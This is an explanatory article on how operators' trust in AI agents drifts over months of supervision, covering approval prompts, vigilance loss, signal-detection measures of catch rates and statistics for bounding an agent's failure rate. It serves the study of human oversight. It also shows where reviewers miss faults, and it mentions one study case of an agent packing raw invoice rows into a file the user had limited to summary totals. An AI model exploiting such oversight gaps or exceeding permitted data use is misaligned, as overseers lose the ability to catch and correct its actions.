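# How operators' trust in AI agents changes over months of use, and how to keep it matched to reliability

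## What does it mean for trust in an AI agent to be calibrated?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. The operator is the person who supervises the agent's work and can approve, stop or correct it. An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task in hand. The idea is older than AI agents. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) date the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when Muir proposed a model for getting people to rely on decision aids to the right degree. Much of the early work concerned industrial plants, aircraft and ships, and research on AI agents has borrowed its vocabulary.

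An engineer works for an online shop where an AI agent maintains the live servers and database. Before each change, the software displays an approval prompt, where the engineer can allow or refuse that one action. Every working day for six months, the engineer has allowed every change and has seen no failure. Reading a change properly takes about five minutes. Should the engineer still read each one?

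### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability is how often the agent does a given kind of task correctly, whatever people think of it. A single success rate can hide how serious the failures are. Two agents may both get 99 changes in 100 right, but one agent's failure is a misspelt label while the other's deletes a table of customer orders. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, predictability and safety as parts of reliability. It suggests fully delegating tasks on which an agent is consistent and safe, and using human checkpoints where it is hard to predict.

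Trust is an attitude of the operator. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust would hardly matter if the engineer could see at a glance whether every change was correct, or if a bad change did no harm.

Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's work, delegating to it or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect reliance to trust. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, which is trust. This attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect this process, so an operator's reliance may not match their trust. On the eve of a big sale,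 the engineer may doubt the agent's database work and still approve forty database changes in an hour because there is no time to do anything else. Lee and See also mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but have no time to engage it.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, also notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they demonstrate. Six months of approvals therefore show that the engineer relied on the agent, but not what the engineer thinks of it.

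### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three properties that Lee and See use to describe how well trust fits a machine. It is the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Wong and colleagues draw it as a graph on which both axes run from 0 to 1, with the system's actual trustworthiness along the bottom and the user's perception of it up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, lies below it. Suppose an agent's database migrations, which move data from one structure to another, succeed 90 times in 100. An engineer who estimates 99 overtrusts the agent, and one who estimates 60 undertrusts it.

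Trusting automation too much or too little can cause problems. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their benefit.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Suppose the supplier replaces the agent's model, and the share of faulty migrations drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. An engineer who goes from "fairly sure" to "a bit surer" has poor resolution. An engineer who hardly reacts when an update makes the agent much worse also has poor resolution.

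Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. Lee and See call the part that concerns functions functional specificity. Suppose the agent gets 98% of routine settings changes right and 90% of migrations, and does equal numbers of each. An engineer who trusts it at 94% on every task looks perfectly calibrated, because 94% is its average, but undertrusts it on settings changes and overtrusts it on migrations. Temporal specificity is the part that concerns time. The agent that handled yesterday's migration well may be working today from an out-of-date description of the database, and an engineer whose trust has high temporal specificity will read today's changes more closely.

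Calibrating trust assumes that someone could, at least in principle, determine the agent's reliability. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers now apply the idea where that assumption fails. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly picks the shorter one, but it has no trees for shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The recommendation was accurate, but knowing that is little help in judging whether the hiker decided well. They argue that calibration needs a known right answer, a stable benchmark and a fixed set of options, and that many real decisions lack all three.

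The objection applies to some of an agent's work. Whether a new database design suits the company may be unclear for years, and the company's goals may change in the meantime. The objection is much weaker for most of what the engineer sees, where a command deletes either the intended rows or the wrong ones. Benk and Sokol themselves accept calibration for well-defined problems like this.

### Complacency, automation bias and loss of vigilance

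One reason an operator might miss a faulty action is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for people's attention. For example, an engineer with their own code to finish might approve a migration after reading only its first line.

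Automation bias is accepting a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can happen even when someone is paying full attention. For example, an engineer may carefully read an agent's report that all tests have passed but never open the test log.

People lose vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare problems over a long period, however hard they try. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites laboratory research from around 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The University of Chichester's *Human attention has natural limits* reports that lifeguards' detection of problems fell significantly after 10 to 30 minutes of monitoring. Experienced lifeguards did better than novices but also declined. An engineer who has carefully read two hundred harmless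 commands in a row may then look straight at a harmful one and approve it.

The distinction matters because telling people to take more care might help the engineer who skims, but would do little for someone in the second hour of reading.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

"Human in the loop" covers several different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who confirms a transaction, one who watches a stream of activity and one who inspects the final product each see different information and have a different workload. Four arrangements matter most for an agent at work.

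The operator can approve each action, as the engineer does. This lets them refuse an action before it does any harm, but each approval interrupts their work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a two-tier version from Amazon, in which the person either confirms the proposed action or takes back control to change its details. Anthropic moved away from approving each action in August 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its plans now start with an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers use, which include the engineer's database.

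In a second arrangement, the agent runs under an auto-approve setting and acts without asking, while the operator watches and interrupts when something looks wrong. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this synchronous oversight. It spares the operator the approval prompts but depends heavily on vigilance, and it works only if trouble develops slowly enough for a person to stop it. In practice, operators mix it with approval. The Singapore Consensus cites usage data in which experienced users auto-approve more often and also interrupt more often.

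An operator who reviews finished work reads the result, perhaps one set of code changes instead of fifty separate commands. The whole is often easier to judge than its pieces. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and some actions cannot be corrected afterwards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to production databases among the irreversible actions. It concludes that reviewing such an action afterwards is not enough when the action carries an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The same applies to ordinary business losses. If the agent has already deleted the orders by the time it asks for approval, the exchange is, in the words of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, "notification rather than control".

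Finally, the operator can audit a sample of past actions from the logs, say one in twenty, and examine each thoroughly. This gives an estimate of the error rate for each kind of task, which is what trust should match. An audit comes too late to prevent a mistake, unless the agent is about to repeat it. But people can pay attention to periodic reviews more easily than to a constant stream of prompts.

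Some supervision happens before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found them restricting what an agent can access and drafting plans with it, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its work afterward. The engineer could, for instance, block the agent from deleting customer data, and would then have fewer commands to read carefully.

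### Bainbridge's irony

Every one of these arrangements needs an operator who can recognise a bad action on sight. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms why this is difficult. Automation leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and both tasks require skills that people maintain through use. An expert who has spent months watching an automatic system may therefore have become an inexperienced operator again. Takeovers also usually happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average even though their skills may have declined.

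Knowledge of the current situation also fades. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time to do this. She found it ironic that supervisors get less practice as the system gets better, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also doubted that making people keep a written log would hold their attention, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

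Bainbridge argued largely from engineering experience, and how much skill supervisors of AI agents lose is a separate, empirical question. Still, her analysis has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. After six months of approving migrations, the engineer may not have written one in that time and may be losing the skill to do so.

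### When less checking is right

None of this means that the engineer must go on reading everything. Reading a change is worth the effort when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

where *p* is the chance that the change is faulty, *c* the catch rate (the share of faulty actions that the operator notices and stops), *L* the loss that a fault would cause and *k* the cost of reading. Say that 1 settings change in 100 is faulty, that the engineer catches half of the faults, that each fault costs $2,000, and that five minutes of the engineer's time costs $5. Reading then saves $10 on average and is worth it. If the agent improves until only 1 change in 1,000 is faulty, reading saves $1 and costs $5, and the engineer does well to stop. For a migration that could destroy $200,000 worth of data, the same fault rate of 1 in 1,000 gives an expected saving of $100, and the engineer should keep reading. The catch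 rate is not fixed, either. An engineer who no longer reads the settings changes may well read the migrations better.

So a fall in scrutiny does not by itself show overtrust. It may be the correct response to an agent that has improved, or to a better idea of where its faults lie. But higher reliability may not always justify less checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, a flight-simulation study, set out a cost function for dividing attention between several tasks, one of them automated, and found that the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. That result comes from one simulated cockpit and one cost function. With the costs in the engineer's example, the chance of a fault makes a large difference to how much checking is worthwhile.

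The argument for reading less also holds only if reliability has risen, and the engineer's six months are weaker evidence of that than they seem. Lee and See observe that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even while occasional faults occur. An engineer who stopped reading in the second month would have seen no failures in the fourth, even if there were some.

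## How can one tell whether an operator's trust is calibrated?

If an engineer has approved everything an agent did for six months, either the agent has made no mistakes or the engineer has missed them. Finding out which requires measuring both the agent's errors and the engineer's trust or checking. To measure trust or checking, researchers have used questionnaires, confidence ratings, counts of approvals and interruptions, time spent checking, and the share of errors caught among those the researchers planted. These measures often give conflicting results, and most of them can drift over months for reasons unrelated to trust.

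### Asking the operator

Most studies of trust in automation use questionnaires. The most common one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, measures trust on a single scale. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, gave it to 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work, and found that separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single one. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, note that a second scale can also appear simply because people tend to answer negatively worded items differently. Over several months it is safer to report both scores, because an average could stay level while an operator's trust and distrust both rose.

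A questionnaire score also doesn't correspond to any figure in the agent's record. Suppose the engineer's trust rises from 4.8 to 5.6 out of 7 while the agent's success rate rises from 97% to 99%. Nobody can tell from these figures whether trust rose too much. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, warn that rating scales used infrequently are poorly suited to measuring a changing attitude, and Wong and colleagues list recall bias among the weaknesses of self-report. An engineer who fills in a form once a quarter may mostly describe the past week.

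Asking an engineer to predict how many of the agent's next 100 migrations will succeed solves the problem of units, because anyone can compare the answer with what happens. But people who answer the same question repeatedly often stop changing their answer. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help. After each decision they learned whether the AI had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, their belief that it would be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases. People whose ratings never changed ended up about 30 points from the AI's real accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else. Biswas and colleagues could not tell whether an unchanged rating reflected an unchanged belief, rounding or boredom with the question.

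A confidence rating measures how sure an engineer is of a single decision, not how much they trust the agent. An engineer can distrust the agent and still feel sure of having checked a change properly. Researchers often grade these ratings with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. When errors are rare, an engineer can score well without catching any of them. For example, if 1 change in 100 is dangerous, an engineer who approves every change with 99% confidence scores about 0.01.

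In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) avoided this by making half of their test requests unsafe. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using four designs of approval prompt. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.210 with a conventional prompt and 0.143 with the most informative one. The mix of requests makes the score meaningful, but operators see a very different mix at work.

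### Approvals and interruptions

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well operators check an agent's requests, though software can easily log every approval for months. For example, Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. They could reach that rate whether they check the prompts very well or hardly at all.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 approval prompts are for dangerous actions. A careful reviewer refuses all 100 and, out of caution, 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 198. That makes 298 refusals and an approval rate of 97.02%. A careless reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts at random, without reading any of them, has nearly the same approval rate, 97%, but stops only about 3 of the 100 dangerous actions.

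The approval rate can also change without any change in the operator. Suppose the engineer sees 900 settings changes and 100 migrations and refuses only 10 of the migrations, for an approval rate of 99%. If the engineer then sets the agent to auto-approve settings changes, the rate drops to 90%, though the engineer judges migrations exactly as before. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with this problem. Participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts in an ordinary human-in-the-loop setting, 46% in an automatic setting and 67% when they had written their own permission policy. The researchers did not treat the 67% as an effect of writing a policy, because those participants saw a prompt only where their policy called for one.

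One also cannot tell from an approval why the operator gave it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so a run of approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline. Experiments comparing people's reported trust in an automated aid with their use of it have had mixed results. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one that found a strong relationship and others in which the two diverged.

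Interruptions are ambiguous in the same way. If the engineer interrupts the agent less in the sixth month than in the first, the agent may be making fewer mistakes, or the engineer may have stopped watching. Some interruptions only add an instruction. Logs of approvals and interruptions help identify the week in which an operator's behaviour changed, but explaining the change takes other evidence.

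### Time spent checking

Time spent checking seems to be a more direct measure of effort, but software usually doesn't record it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied seven months of reviews by 400 people who repeatedly assessed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The median time from the opening of a request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. That time includes waiting in a queue, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers took more care. Their comments on the code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues suspect that people took longer to get round to each request and then inspected it less, though fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved.

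Even reading time depends on what there is to read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 38.6 seconds when the prompt listed the agent's earlier steps in order, and 33.2 seconds when it also stated their combined effect. The faster group approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, and the slower group approved 39 of 120. That difference could be chance, but there was no sign that faster checks were worse. Time is most useful for comparing an operator's earlier and later checks on the same kind of task and the same screen. If the engineer used to spend five minutes checking a migration and now spends eight seconds, they can hardly be reading it.

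### Catch rate and signal detection

The catch rate measures how well the operator does their job of stopping faulty actions. Calculating it requires knowing which actions were faulty, so researchers usually plant the faults. A person who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so the share of safe actions blocked is needed too. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which people approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. In more than 40,000 plays, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

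Signal detection theory combines the two numbers to estimate separately how well people can tell dangerous actions from safe ones and how willing they are to refuse. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

Imagine that every action arouses some amount of suspicion in the operator. Dangerous actions arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the operator refuses anything above a certain threshold. A hit is a refusal of a dangerous action, and a false alarm is a needless refusal of a safe one. Sensitivity, or *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that the two groups arouse:

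*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The careless reviewer has a *d*′ of 0 because they refuse 3% of dangerous actions and 3% of safe ones. The careful reviewer's perfect hit rate would make *d*′ infinite, so analysts lower such rates to slightly below 100% before calculating *d*′.

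Response bias is the position of the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate it as

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

For an operator deciding whether to refuse, a higher *c* means demanding stronger evidence of danger. (This *c* has nothing to do with the catch rate *c* in the earlier formula for when reading is worthwhile.)

Now suppose an operator's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%. What this means depends on the needless refusals.

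| | Dangerous actions refused | Safe actions refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Later, if needless refusals also fall | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Later, if needless refusals stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |

If needless refusals fall to 0.5%, the operator can tell good actions from bad as well as before and has only become less willing to refuse. If they stay at 3%, the operator has lost most of that ability. *c* rises in that case too, but only because it is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, which have moved closer together. The catch rates in this example come from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which compared prompts early and late in a session. Anthropic doesn't report the rate of needless refusals, so its testers could fit either of the later rows.

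A change in an operator's willingness to refuse may be appropriate, just as reading less can be when an agent improves. Whether the new threshold is right depends on the agent's error rate and the consequences of a mistake, and *d*′ and *c* measure neither.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss such a shift. Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than those who worked alone. In two of the three groups with recommendations, this threshold also dropped between the ten training trials and the ten test trials. People who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing sets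 with the theme from sets without it, but their thresholds shifted just as much. The study covered only twenty trials rather than six months of use, but it shows that a threshold can move quickly.

Both quantities can also change at the same time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of safe ones. With the most informative prompt, they refused 76% and 14%. By the formula, *d*′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so people became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and also more willing to refuse.

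Sensitivity depends on how often a person reads the changes as well as on their skill. An engineer who reads every change, catches 80% of the dangerous ones and needlessly refuses 2% of the rest has a *d*′ of 2.9. If the same engineer starts approving half of the changes unread, the rates fall to 40% and 1%, and *d*′ falls to 2.1, even though the engineer is as skilled as before. To separate lost skill from skipped reading, a study also needs to record whether the person opened each change.

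An operator's catch rate also depends on the display. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) asks whether the signs of a problem are accessible and observable, and whether they appear in time, before asking whether the overseer can detect them. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The user had allowed only summary totals, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows. Nobody could catch that from a prompt that shows only the file name and the recipient, so a low catch rate on such cases reflects the prompt rather than the operator's trust.

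### The "Looks Fine to Me" study

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared several of these measures in one experiment. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. Others noticed only afterwards that their attention had lapsed. One of them started paying attention again when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

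The main experiment had 36 participants with at least basic skill in the programming language Python. In one laboratory session, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task directly into the participant's file. Two of the functions were correct, and two had a blatant defect that made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The other two passed the tests but had a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly they had checked the solution and how confident they were that it met the requirements.

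Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Average confidence was nearly the same for resolved and missed defects, at 4.30 and 4.12 in the first round of three tasks and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Seeing their results between the rounds did not significantly improve participants' calibration. Confidence ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that participants were checking well.

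Counting participants' activity would have been falsely reassuring too. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the compulsory tests, but in 23 of these the extra check was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35, and understood that evidence in 30. They then fixed 26 of those 30 defects, and fixed two more in other ways. In five cases, participants had proof of the defect but did not recognise it.

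Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign than their confidence of whether they had caught a defect, but only when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on average for the one they resolved. Comparing ratings between people was not informative, because those who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect, against 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect rather than looking for it. Longer tasks did not necessarily have higher catch rates. Participants caught 75% of the defects in the billing task, which took 6.1 minutes on average, but only 8% in a timetabling task that took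 8.7 minutes. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish catches from misses.

The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Overall, it made almost no difference. Participants caught 38.9% of silent defects that came before a blatant one in the round and 40% of those that came after. But they caught 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came immediately after the blatant one, compared with 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. On this evidence, a single success might be enough to undo the effect of a failure.

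That would matter a great deal for an agent that rarely fails, but the numbers are very small. The 11 cases came from six people, and one more catch would have doubled their catch rate to 18%. The groups did the tasks in different orders, and some defects were far harder to catch than others. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for these factors, but with so few cases an adjustment has limited power to correct for them. The subgroup counts also add up to 13 catches in 35, one fewer than the overall figure of 40% implies. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

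The 39% catch rate also does not transfer directly to everyday work. Four of every six functions were faulty, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than the engineer has after six uneventful months. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check a high-stakes task more.

### What a study lasting months would need

A study of how calibration changes over months needs many known errors. By a rough calculation, researchers need about 100 in each period they compare, such as five for each of 20 operators, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%. They need more if some operators are much better than others. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes the difficulty of choosing between such empirical tests, which take a lot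 of resources, and simple checklists, which may be ineffective. The errors must be equally hard to spot in each period, because moving from billing defects to timetabling defects would look like a collapse in vigilance. They must also be rare among the actions that operators see. About a third of the commands in scalex.dev's game were threats, and people who expect danger that often will not behave like the engineer. Researchers can use the safe actions between the known errors to measure the rate of needless refusals.

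Researchers should test the same people repeatedly, starting in their first weeks with the agent, so that each person has a baseline. Asking them at each test to predict the agent's success rate on each kind of task would show whether their predictions change along with the share of its errors they catch. Walker and colleagues argue that the range of situations a person has met measures experience better than time alone. After six months, an engineer who has approved a thousand settings changes but only two migrations is still a beginner at supervising migrations.

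A log of model updates is just as necessary, because the agent may have changed by the sixth month. In the study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. But suppliers updated all four main agents during that time, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the code the agents wrote. The reviewers may have become lax, or they may have responded sensibly to better work. A study that recorded the date of each update and audited the error rate before and after it could check whether people's trust changed when the agent did.

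Finally, researchers have to account for operators who drop out of the data. Yu and colleagues analysed only the 400 reviewers, out of 2,494, who had assessed at least ten pull requests, and those who stopped sooner may have differed from them. Operators also drop out when they turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts.

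When operators drop out of a study, the average share of errors caught can change even if nobody's vigilance has. Suppose 50 operators catch 60% of known errors and another 50 catch 20%, for an average of 40%. If 30 of the more careful operators tire of the prompts and switch them off, the average among those who remain falls to 31%. If 30 of the less careful ones switch them off instead, it rises to 49%. To distinguish this effect from a real change in vigilance, researchers have to record who stopped, when they stopped, and how many errors they were catching before.

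## How much trust does a long run of success justify?

The engineer at the online shop can't run a study like that, but does have the agent's record. Suppose the agent makes 50 changes a day and the engineer has seen no failure in 60 working days, or 3,000 changes. How often might the agent still fail?

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* on each change, independently of the others. The chance that one change succeeds is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* changes in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the agent failed once in 100 changes, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be less than one in a trillion, so the engineer can rule that out. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set the chance of a clean run to 5%:

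(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate at 3/*n* after *n* changes without a failure. Any higher rate would produce such a long clean run less than 5% of the time. For 3,000 changes the bound is 0.1%. An agent that fails at that rate will fail about three times in the next 3,000 changes, and has a 95% chance of failing at least once.

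Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a damaged blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

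### A best estimate

The bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. For a best guess, the engineer can use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the evidence) and updates it. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability of each rate is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this updated distribution, the posterior mean, is

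∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the next change will fail. After 3,000 clean changes it is 1/3,002, or about 0.033%, which means about one failure in the next 3,000.

A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the record, so the estimate never reaches zero. It also gives even odds that the agent fails more often than it succeeds, which is a strange thing to believe about a working agent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) make this objection in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* and show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when the record contains no failures. For example, another standard "neutral" prior would halve the engineer's estimate.

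They recommend using prior knowledge. In their example, 167 patients received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old contrast agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the 95% bound to 0.11%. Prior knowledge can also raise an estimate. Suppose a similar AI agent failed on 2 of 1,000 changes at the same company, and the engineer considers that experience fully relevant. Adding the 3,000 clean changes gives 2 failures in 4,000, or 0.05%, instead of 0.033%.

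### Failures that nobody notices

So far the engineer has noticed every failure. In practice, a migration that silently drops a few old orders looks like a success until a customer complains. If the engineer notices only a share *s* of failures, the rule of three limits the rate of noticed failures, *s* × *p*, to 3/*n*. The bound on the real failure rate is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/(*s* × *n*).

If an engineer notices one failure in five, slightly better than the 17% that Anthropic's testers managed early in a session, then 3,000 apparently clean changes put an upper bound of 0.5% on the agent's failure rate. At that rate, the next 3,000 changes would include about 15 failures, of which the engineer would notice about three. About 15 may also have gone unnoticed in the first 3,000.

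Checking less makes the agent's record look better. Suppose an agent fails once in 500 changes, or about six times in 3,000. An engineer who notices half of all failures has a 5% chance of seeing no failures in those 3,000 changes, while one who notices a tenth of them has a 55% chance.

The engineer's attention may also change during the run. Each clean change adds evidence only in proportion to the chance that the engineer would have noticed a failure. Suppose the engineer noticed half of all failures in the first 1,000 changes, then began to skim and noticed one in twenty during the next 2,000. The first 1,000 changes count as 500 fully checked ones, and the next 2,000 count as only 100. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/600, or 0.5%. If the engineer went back and examined 300 of the skimmed changes thoroughly enough to find any failure, those 300 would provide three times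 as much evidence as skimming all 2,000 did.

### When a check is worth its cost

With an estimate of the failure rate, the engineer can apply the earlier rule and check a change when *p* × *c* × *L* (failure rate × catch rate × loss) exceeds the cost of checking, *k*. Suppose *p* is 0.001, and a two-minute check costs $2 and catches half of all failures. For a change that could lose the company $10,000, the check saves

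0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5

on average and is worth making. For a change that could lose $100, it saves 5 cents and isn't. The two sides balance at a loss of $4,000.

The 0.001 in this example is the upper bound. Winkler and colleagues argue that decisions should use the posterior mean instead, because a cautious input doesn't always give a cautious answer. They became interested in the problem when co-author Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, lower than the 5.3% given by the posterior mean with a prior based on expert advice.

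The choice determines whether the engineer should read the $10,000 changes. The table compares the average saving from a check with its $2 cost, after 3,000 changes with no noticed failure.

| Failure rate used | Rate | Saving on a $10,000 change | Saving on a $100 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, if the engineer notices every failure | 0.1% | $5.00 | $0.05 |
| Posterior mean, if the engineer notices every failure | 0.033% | $1.67 | $0.02 |
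| Upper bound, if the engineer notices one in five | 0.5% | $25.00 | $0.25 |
| Posterior mean, if the engineer notices one in five | 0.17% | $8.33 | $0.08 |

An engineer who notices every failure and uses the posterior mean should stop checking the $10,000 changes. One who notices only a fifth of failures should keep checking them, whichever figure they use. Nobody needs to check the $100 changes just to prevent losses.

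But the formula leaves out another benefit of checking, which is learning how often the agent fails. If the engineer stops checking the $100 changes altogether, the agent could get much worse at them without anyone knowing. Checking one random change in 50 would cost $2 a day.

### New kinds of task

A record predicts future failures only if the future work resembles the past work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. If the engineer's 3,000 changes were 2,940 settings changes and 60 migrations, the bound would still be about 0.1% for settings changes, but 3/60, or 5%, for migrations. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in systems such as self-driving cars, likewise estimates a separate failure rate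 for each situation.

Some evidence carries over from one situation to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through the winter without failing and must now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. Under cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving has a limited effect, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether the car is at least as safe in summer.

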